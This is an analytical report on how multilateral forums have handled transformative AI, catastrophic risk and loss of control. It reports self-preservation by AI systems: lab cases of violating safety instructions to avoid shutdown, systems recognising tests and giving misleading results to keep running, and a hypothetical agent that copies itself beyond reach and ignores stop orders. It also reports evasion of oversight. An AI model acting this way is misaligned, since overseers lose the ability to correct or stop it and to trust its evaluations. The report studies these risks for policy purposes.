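# Why multilateral forums have been slow to address transformative AI, and what would change their agendas

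## What are transformative AI and an international agenda?

Governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in many international meetings, from the United Nations (UN) General Assembly to a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. They have said much less there about AI that could remake whole societies or escape human control, and they have committed to even less. Whether this makes them slow depends on the definition of "transformative AI" and on what counts as being on an "agenda", and people use both terms loosely.

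### Transformative AI and related terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI systems can do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that they can perform, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. The third is that a technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of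 such a transition.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system need not resemble a human mind or be good at everything to count. One that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would be transformative if it sped up science enough. The term is often used interchangeably with two others that have different meanings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ, and the one Karnofsky quoted required any task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Karnofsky thought that either would probably be transformative, but that transformative AI could arrive without being either. Economists have adopted his phrase, but *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* opens with a prediction about systems that match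 or exceed human cognition across virtually all domains, perhaps within a decade, which is closer to AGI.

People also use "transformative" in a weaker sense, which causes confusion. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* surveyed usage and found the word applied to everything from the modest reorganisation of industries that AI already causes to a second industrial revolution, with "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" in between. Diplomatic texts often use the word and its relatives. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an African declaration on AI's "transformative potential" and a UN compact on how digital technologies are "dramatically transforming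 our world". A delegate can accept either phrase without considering change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the vocabulary alone is poor evidence that a forum has taken up transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. A frontier model is not necessarily transformative. The term is useful to governments because it identifies particular products of particular firms. Very few countries develop these models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

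None of these terms implies harm, and a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution could go well. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, is the risk of harm on a global scale, including mass death or permanent loss of human control. An example would be a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone with no training in biology produced using an AI model. The United Nations panel names biotechnology among the fields in which advanced AI may let novices do harm, although it does not describe this case. It also warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

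Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there is no clear path to regaining control, and distinguishes systems that actively undermine human control from people who passively give it up. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, would actively undermine control if it copied itself onto servers that its operator could not reach and kept running after the operator ordered it to stop. People would passively give up control if the managers of an electricity grid handed over one decision after another to an AI system until nobody was left who could run the grid without it.

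People disagree about how close any of this is. The United Nations panel reports that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These results show that the behaviour occurs when researchers arrange the conditions for it, but they don't show how likely a permanent loss of control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often leaves "control" undefined, and discusses a suggestion to grade cases by severity and persistence. The grading seems useful because a system that ignores a stop command for ten minutes has escaped control in some sense, but only a severe and lasting escape belongs under catastrophic risk. A government that wants a treaty clause on loss of control will have to say which it means.

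### The forums

Natorski uses the classic definition of multilateralism, which is the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles. A multilateral forum is a standing body or regular meeting in which several governments discuss issues or make decisions together. Companies, scientists and campaigners attend many of these meetings, and their role can seem hard to distinguish from that of governments. Natorski argues that states still have the decisive say over the agenda, the outcome of negotiations and what happens afterwards.

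| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Do its decisions bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states, with one vote each | Resolutions on almost any international subject; the UN budget; new UN bodies | No, apart from the UN's budget and internal affairs |
| UN Security Council | 15 states; China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members with a veto | Measures against threats to international peace and security, including sanctions | Yes, its formal decisions bind all UN members |
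| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the European Union also attends | Joint statements, shared principles, voluntary codes | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Leaders' declarations and joint work programmes | No |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | About 40 countries, mostly rich ones | Recommendations, formal decisions, shared data and standards | Formal decisions can bind members; recommendations, the form it chose for AI in 2019, do not |
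| AI summit series | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges | No |

The table shows a trade-off between legitimacy and the power to bind countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke calls the UN the only universal platform for global governance and sees legitimacy as its value to many countries. His view reflects his former role negotiating on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The General Assembly, where all those countries sit, can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every country, but the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, can each block its decisions. Oweke judges the effects of the summits' declarations and pledges "uneven and unclear at best".

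Membership of the clubs is less fixed than a table suggests. Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* notes that the United States, which holds the G20 presidency, did not invite South Africa, one of the group's 21 members, to the leaders' summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The host can also cut topics from the agenda. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) describes a US effort to streamline a G20 agenda that it finds unwieldy.

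### Four stages of an agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, come up for discussion and decision. A problem can be discussed without being decided, so Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* examines both why only some problems reach government agendas and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach them. For international forums, it helps to divide the process more finely.

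A subject is mentioned when a speaker or a text refers to it. Governments have scheduled it once they set aside time for it in a session or working group, or order a report on it. They are negotiating it when delegations bargain over wording about what to do. They have made a commitment when they accept a text in which they promise to do something, or not to do it, specifically enough that others can tell whether they kept the promise. A commitment need not be legally binding. Most of what states have agreed on AI in these forums is soft law, which carries political weight but no legal obligation.

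Multilateral forums can be quick to mention a subject but slow to schedule discussions or negotiate on it. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" about a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is quick by diplomatic standards. Scheduling took longer at the UN, which set the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026. Negotiation is further off, because the Dialogue produces summaries rather than negotiated agreements. Governments could add a negotiated outcome when they review the Dialogue's founding document, which Oweke expects them to do between October 2027 and August 2028. They could also close the Dialogue, which would set the subject back.

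How narrowly one defines the subject also matters, because governments can negotiate at length about AI and do no more than mention catastrophic risk. The G20 may be a similar case. According to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*, the American presidency replaced most of the previous agenda with three themes: deregulation, energy supply and "SI", the White House's abbreviation for super intelligence. Superintelligence is therefore on the G20's agenda, but that doesn't mean anyone will discuss loss of control, and the other two themes suggest at least as much interest in building the technology as in restraining it.

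### Kingdon's account of how problems reach an agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up some problems and ignore others in a 1984 book on the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, like three streams, and in any order. He rejected the idea that a policymaker notices a problem, officials work out possible solutions and the policymaker picks the best. Major change becomes possible only when the streams meet, that is, when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal already exists, and those in power have the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

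Policymakers have time for only a fraction of the problems they could address, so importance alone does not put a problem on the agenda. Sometimes a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm such as an oil spill on a popular coast, draws political attention to a problem. Kingdon cautioned that on a crowded agenda even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". How people describe a problem also matters. Over five decades, as Cairney and Zahariadis recall, people have understood tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a private vice, as a public harm and as part of an epidemic, and each description implies a different policy or none.

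Proposals circulate for years among officials, researchers and interest groups, who revise them until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. Kingdon called this process softening. Because attention can shift much faster, someone has to prepare a proposal beforehand and wait. He called these people policy entrepreneurs. In an international forum, the nearest equivalent is a sponsor, a government or official who commits effort and reputation to bringing a subject before the others. Attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution is available, so the lack of a proposal can keep a problem off the agenda.

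Privatisation in Britain is a simple example. The problem, as a new government understood it, was state-owned industries that it did not want to invest in. The proposal was to sell them, and the government's arrival in office provided the political opportunity. Selling was technically easier for telephones than for railways. With the same political will behind both sales, the government sold a majority of British Telecom in 1984, but the railways stayed in public hands until the 1990s. Germany also sold state holdings, but its opportunity came with the reunification of East and West.

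Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 meaningful applications of the scheme between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They worry that its flexibility makes it hard to say exactly what each stream consists of and what it causes. The worry is fair, because after the event one can nearly always find three streams that met, or one that was missing. The scheme explains a delay only if there is separate evidence of which element was missing at the time.

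Kingdon's account is also hard to apply between states, because he built it for a country with a government. In it, the President can raise problems and the bureaucracy can supply answers. States have no central government above them to do either, and nobody can outvote a reluctant great power and then make it comply. *Institutional Adaptation in Slow Motion* (Laurens 2023) adapts the account to this setting and applies it to the UN treaty against desertification.

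Laurens changes Kingdon's account of the political moment most. His ingredients were the national mood, organised political forces and the make-up of the government. She replaces them with conditions at three levels: the norms that prevail internationally, domestic politics inside each member state, and the culture of the organisation itself. A proposal has to fit the norms and also satisfy governments with different domestic priorities, so she expects receptivity to be harder to produce than in a single country. International authority also rests more on consent than on office, which gives scientists, campaigners and the permanent staff of a treaty body a better chance of acting as policy entrepreneurs. In the desertification case, the main entrepreneurs were the treaty's secretariat and independent scientists.

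Windows, on the other hand, become more predictable, because treaty members meet on a regular calendar. Each conference is a chance to put a proposal forward without waiting for a disaster, but that chance is lost if the members do not recognise the problem or no government is receptive.

Laurens also expects entrepreneurs to choose the solution that comes most easily to mind, usually one that a neighbouring or highly visible institution already uses. Proposals for AI seem to fit this expectation, since scholars have modelled proposed AI bodies on the international climate panel, the nuclear energy agency and the physics laboratory CERN. A 2023 survey cited by Natorski mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. A shortage of ideas therefore does not obviously explain the delay, though a count of scholars' proposals does not show how many of them governments have softened into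 something they could accept.

The desertification treaty gives some idea of the normal pace of change in treaties. After concluding it, delegates took almost two decades to adopt the two changes that Laurens studied, an extension of its scope beyond drylands and a new institution for scientific advice. Three years of AI summits is short by comparison. But the normal pace for treaties may be too slow for AI. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

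## What have the forums said and done about transformative AI?

AI in general reached international agendas quickly. Within two years of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late November 2022, the UN Security Council had met on AI, the G7 had written a code of conduct for developers, governments had held two AI summits, and the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions and a digital compact. What governments wrote about catastrophic risk and loss of control is a better test of whether they have been slow to address transformative AI.

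### Quick attention in 2023 and 2024

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, convened by the United Kingdom, which held the presidency that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and he supported creating a new UN body to govern the technology. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. The one UN body that can impose measures on every member therefore heard about extinction risk within eight months of ChatGPT's release. But the Council adopted no text, and Russia's representative thought the discussion belonged with experts in specialised bodies.

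G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and at the end of October they published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists risks that developers should look for, such as AI helping people make biological or nuclear weapons, or models copying themselves or training other models. Self-copying is a standard example of loss of control, although the code does not use that term. The code is voluntary and addresses companies, so it does not commit any government to checking what they do.

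The Bletchley Park summit opened two days later. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed its declaration, which names two sources of catastrophic harm: deliberate misuse, and unintended loss of control over models that do not follow human intent. The governments were much less specific about what to do. They agreed to identify shared risks, support research, set their own policies and meet again. The British hosts also arranged for Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

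At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises in the whole record. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks, each setting thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder for them to check whether it has respected a threshold that it chose and measures itself. Two years later the United Nations panel reported that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their internal thresholds, but that no standard evaluation or external verification existed.

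Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also adopted a statement in Seoul, but China did not join it. They included a model's ability to evade human oversight or replicate itself without human approval among the severe risks. They also said they would work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit produced none. This plan was the closest governments came to negotiating about loss of control, because a shared threshold would have been a rule about what to do.

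The General Assembly, meanwhile, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The first, sponsored by the United States and more than 120 other countries and adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The second, sponsored by China and adopted in July, was on capacity-building, meaning help for countries to obtain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Neither mentions AGI, superintelligence, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The March resolution does contain a real restriction on a different subject, asking states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights.

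The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, has a chapter on AI that aims to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). The chapter does not mention catastrophic risk either. It makes two verifiable promises, to set up a scientific panel and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and governments kept both within two years. The promises were to study and discuss AI, and both bodies could take up catastrophic risk if their members wished.

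### Growth comes first in 2025 and 2026

G7 leaders returned to AI at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, with a statement on "AI for prosperity". *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) pointed out that the governance of the leading models was mostly absent, although the G7 had written the code of conduct less than two years before. The main initiatives were a challenge to speed up government use of AI and a roadmap to help small firms adopt it. Shamir and Khullar saw this as part of a wider shift, in which the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability.

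They suggested that rapid progress might itself explain the shift, because governments compete to profit from a valuable technology when they see it advancing. This is possible, but rapid progress could also have made governments more worried, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew far more signatories than Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, behind a non-binding declaration. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* put the number above 90 and described the principles as voluntary. The preamble, as printed in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, calls AI an "inflection point" and refers to the world that future generations will inherit, but the programme is mostly about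 spreading AI's benefits. The declaration has seven pillars, and *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development among them. The pillar closest to catastrophic risk concerns secure and trusted systems, a phrase that also covers the reliability of ordinary products such as a bank's chatbot.

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the heads of frontier AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, one of them on a safer digital space for minors. Beyond child safety, the AI discussions concerned supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The month before, officials had updated the system through which companies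 report on the Hiroshima code, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process. Officials can keep working on a subject for years after it has left the leaders' agenda, but then nobody with the authority to turn that work into an obligation is discussing it.

### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March, held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day session in person, and published their preliminary report on 1 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes six to seven years over each assessment. The AI panel reports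 every year, which leaves no time for the thorough review by outside scientists that the IPCC's longer cycle allows.

The panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Testing does not solve this, because leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. An evaluator who sees a model behave well therefore cannot tell whether it is safe or has noticed the test.

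The panel also describes how AI could speed up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often on tasks of eight hours. The panel treats these results as a minimum because AI has improved since researchers published them. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI faster. The panel says this would make loss of control more likely, because systems that might outsmart people would be harder to control. Bengio told journalists that he did not know whether this would happen, and that some people in the companies thought it could be as little as 18 months away.

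According to the press release, United Nations (2026), the panel's overall finding is that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. The finding does not estimate how likely such harm is. The panel also lists what it does not know. For example, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the panel says the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. The panel's founding resolution excludes military AI from its work.

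The panel mentions AGI and superintelligence only in a sentence on how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. It comes closest to discussing transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, in its section on the economy. There it cites a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero, once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The same paragraph cites estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Serious forecasts therefore differ enormously, and the paragraph gives finance ministers no advice on which one to prepare for.

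The panel's lack of advice is deliberate. The UN had announced beforehand, in UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, that the panel would not set rules or prescribe policy. Journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on this, and one asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the UN transcript of the briefing, he recalled that the US government had restored access to two of Anthropic's models only the night before. Washington had made the company disable them worldwide for 18 days, so one government could evidently act on a frontier model in a way that no international forum could.

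Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said facts get distorted when they are mixed with preferences, and cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Another journalist objected that the IPCC had also largely described the science 30 years ago, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do. Bengio replied that the UN had separated the two jobs, and that the Global Dialogue had the political mandate to seek agreement on what to do. Ressa said the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following week.

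That reply is unconvincing because the scientists are leaving the decision to the Dialogue, which ends in a summary by its co-chairs and cannot prescribe anything. The panel does go slightly beyond description in places. It says that rapid, coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries, and it calls a UN platform for talks with frontier developers a promising option. Neither remark includes a limit that a government could adopt or reject.

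A week after the panel's report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown it was independent. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat is in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The panel warns that developers test their own products, but it relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this proves improper influence. Dignum had supported creating the panel, as a member of the UN advisory body that recommended it.

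The panel's report had already partly answered these points. Its members serve as UN experts on mission and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These safeguards are a reasonable answer to worries about governments giving orders, but they do little about money or outside interests. The panel could easily publish declarations covering both.

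Tucker and colleagues also complained that the report smooths over disagreement. Ressa had presented the consensus as a strength. She said that forty scientists from different contexts drift towards the centre, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum on which they all agree. But the report states that no member is expected to endorse every point. A government that doubts the passages on loss of control cannot tell from the report whether two members dissented or fifteen.

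Their remaining complaint concerns the agenda. They could not see why the report gave such prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they noted are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The complaint seems fair for frontier AI, which runs through the whole report, but weaker for catastrophic risk. Loss of control takes up part of one of the eight main findings and shares one of the seven subject chapters with cyberattacks, faked media and the environment. The panel's example topics for future briefs include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not loss of control.

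### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met for the first session of the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. Not all members attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Both country counts are far higher than the 28 at Bletchley.

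The programme covered risk, with one of its four thematic sessions on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and another on human rights and human oversight, according to Tanner and colleagues. UN Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. A red line is an AI use or behaviour that governments agree to prohibit outright, so he was asking for more than discussion.

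For *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori interviewed the co-chairs of the panel and of the Dialogue on the eve of the meeting. Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, raised catastrophic harm, but the diplomats chairing the Dialogue had other concerns. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia talked about AI as a possible equaliser between countries, about propaganda, and about developing countries' fear of falling too far behind to catch up. Egriselda López of El Salvador talked about better public services and countries that still lack basic connectivity.

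The co-chairs' summary reflects these concerns. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks
- the need to close gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

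None of the four convergences mentions frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Delegations may have raised loss of control anyway, since a list of convergences omits the topics they disputed as well as those they ignored. But the list does show that five days after the panel's report came out, the co-chairs could not report emerging agreement on its most serious warning. In the consultations beforehand, governments had ranked capacity-building first.

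Experts at a Brookings forum later in July disagreed about the session. Some thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Tanner and colleagues report that others found the talks abstract and the path forward unclear. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

### How far the subject has moved

The table compares five of the texts. Its last column shows which of the four stages (mentioned, scheduled, negotiated, committed to) each text reached on catastrophic risk and loss of control. The column is limited to these risks because almost all of the texts would score higher for AI in general.

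| Text | Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | Does it name catastrophic risk or loss of control? | Does it oblige anyone to act? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes, catastrophic harm and problems of control | No | Scheduled |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | Only as "severe" risks | Not legally; companies promised safety frameworks and limits | Commitment, by companies only |
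| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | No | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | No | No | Not legally; governments promised a panel and a Dialogue | Not mentioned by name, but it created places to discuss it |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | In passing | Yes, both | No | Scheduled, as a report that governments ordered |

The Security Council's 2023 meeting reached only the first stage, because speakers raised the risk of extinction but the Council planned no further work on it. In the Hiroshima code, as in the Seoul commitments, governments described a danger and companies took on the duties. New Delhi reached the first stage at most, and the Chinese-sponsored resolution did not reach it. The Geneva Dialogue scheduled time for safety in general, and delegations could choose to discuss loss of control then.

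Governments were quick to mention catastrophic risk and reasonably quick to schedule discussion of it, but in three years no forum opened negotiations on what governments themselves would do to prevent people from losing control of AI. Governments promised only to study and to meet, while companies made the specific promises.

Progress has not been steady either. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 but did not mention it in 2026. The ministers in Seoul announced work on shared thresholds in 2024, but in 2026 the panel found that developers still set their own. Slow procedure, which can explain why a negotiation takes ten years, does not easily explain why governments did not take a step they had already agreed on.

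## How do time horizons delay attention?

The worst outcomes from AI may be years away, and people tend to blame the neglect of distant dangers on short-termism, a term that covers several problems. Leaders pay for safeguards now, while most of the benefit comes after they have left office. People also find it hard to worry about a disaster that has never happened. Forums move so slowly that the technology may have changed by the time they meet. These problems need different remedies. Longer terms of office, for example, might make leaders more patient but would not speed up the General Assembly.

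### Costs now, benefits later

Suppose a government hosts an AI summit and proposes a binding limit on the most dangerous models. It immediately comes into conflict with companies that want to release those models and with governments that want the economic growth. The benefit is preventing a catastrophe that would have happened perhaps ten years later. Voters rarely reward a politician for that, and by then the politician has usually left office.

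In a hypothetical case where a catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years, a leader with four years left in office would see a fifth of the danger fall within their own term. If their country had 1% of the world's population, it would get about 1% of the benefit of preventing a global disaster. A leader who counted only benefits to their own people during their own term would count 0.2% of the total (a fifth of 1%), but would still bear the political burden of making the proposal. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, called existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, "typically transnational and intergenerational". In this example, the two properties together weaken the leader's incentive to act more than either would alone.

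This is an extreme case, since real leaders also care about their reputations and their grandchildren. But the AI summits have changed host each time, which makes it easy to announce something and leave others to deliver it. In Seoul, ministers could take credit for promising to work on shared risk thresholds, with the result due at a later summit in Paris. The change of host may not be why the plan failed, since many of the same governments attended both meetings.

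UN officials have recognised the problem since at least September 2021, when Guterres published a report, *Our Common Agenda*, that used the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism". The report also proposed institutions to represent future generations and manage catastrophic risks, according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021). Three years later governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, on the same day as the Global Digital Compact.

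The Declaration on Future Generations has had little visible effect on decisions about AI. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue both came from the Global Digital Compact rather than the Declaration, and the New Delhi declaration mentions future generations but has a programme mostly about the present. The Declaration on Future Generations is not legally binding, and it gives nobody the power to block or reopen a decision on behalf of people not yet born, so a delegation can ignore it without consequence. Two years is a short time for a new norm to take hold, and the Declaration may matter more later.

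### Dangers without precedent

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) separates two kinds of problem by how much experience people have to learn from. In the tragedy of the commons, many people each have a reason to deplete a shared resource, but societies can learn over time to act together. A fishing community that empties one bay, for example, can learn from the experience before it empties the next. The "uncommons" are rare catastrophic risks, which people misperceive and mismanage because they have so little experience of them.

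Wiener, a law professor, gave several causes. One, which he called the unavailability heuristic, is that people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a permanent loss of control over AI. Another is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit normally makes a company careful, but it works badly if the disaster would bankrupt the company many times over or leave no court to hear the case.

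He thought the best argument for precaution against such risks was the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. That seems right, because governments are uncertain about nearly everything they do, but they can usually try a policy, watch what happens and correct it. They could not do this after a permanent loss of control.

Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers people have lived through. This fits the record of the forums quite well. The warning to the Security Council about human extinction, for instance, came from a scientist. Experts can get a danger mentioned because a speaker needs nobody's consent to bring it up. But governments have to give something up to negotiate, and they may not do so without pressure from voters. This is an inference from Wiener's argument,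 and the record of the forums doesn't prove it.

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 mentions of existential risks in documents from the UN Digital Library. Of these, 67 (69%) were about nuclear war, and the other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk as a general category. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to existential risks, and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, much as the UN already deals with nuclear war and with asteroids that could hit the Earth.

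The figures don't establish what caused the pattern. Wiener would predict the attention to nuclear war, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki make it the one item on the list that people can easily picture. But states founded the UN to keep the peace, so one would expect its documents to dwell on war anyway. Asteroids fit Wiener's argument less well, since governments have made arrangements against a catastrophic impact even though no living person has seen one. The count of mentions also depends on wording, because a document can discuss a danger at length without describing it as a threat to human survival. The study came out before ChatGPT, so it provides a baseline for the UN rather than a current picture.

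A forum can work on a subject for years and still leave out the worst case. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, published a brief on this problem in 2024. The G20 had set up a working group on disaster risk the year before, but the group had no integrated focus on global catastrophes. According to the brief, official risk assessments prioritize the most likely and frequent events, and even climate agreements lack specific provisions for unlikely catastrophes such as tipping points. Forums on AI may similarly cover biased hiring software thoroughly while hardly addressing loss of control.

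The UN's follow-up to its first Global Risk Report also leans towards familiar harms. The commitments that IISD lists include a task team on how false information affects the UN's own work. The Secretary-General also promised a second risk report by December 2026 and procedures for responding to complex global shocks, which would be useful in an AI catastrophe.

### Slower than the technology

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, and the Dialogue promised in it first met on 6 July 2026, about 21.5 months later. The General Assembly did not establish the scientific panel until August 2025, after what Onmanorama (2026) describes as intergovernmental negotiations and broad consultations. Governments therefore spent roughly half of the 21.5 months agreeing the terms, before any scientists were appointed.

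At the United Nations panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 8 to 41 over 21.5 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 21.5 months | Growth in task length | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 | about 8-fold | a working day |
| 4 months | 5.4 | about 40-fold | a working week |

The second session of the Dialogue is due ten months after the first. If the trend continues, the length of tasks AI systems can complete will grow another three- to sixfold in that time.

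It is easy to read too much into this calculation. The difference between four and seven months changes the answer by a factor of five. The figure also covers only certain software tasks, although The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* presented it as a doubling of "task complexity" in general. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, an account of the international report that Bengio leads, describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning impressive at mathematics and coding but unreliable elsewhere. Task length does not measure danger either, so a system that can work eight times as long is not therefore eight times as likely to escape control.

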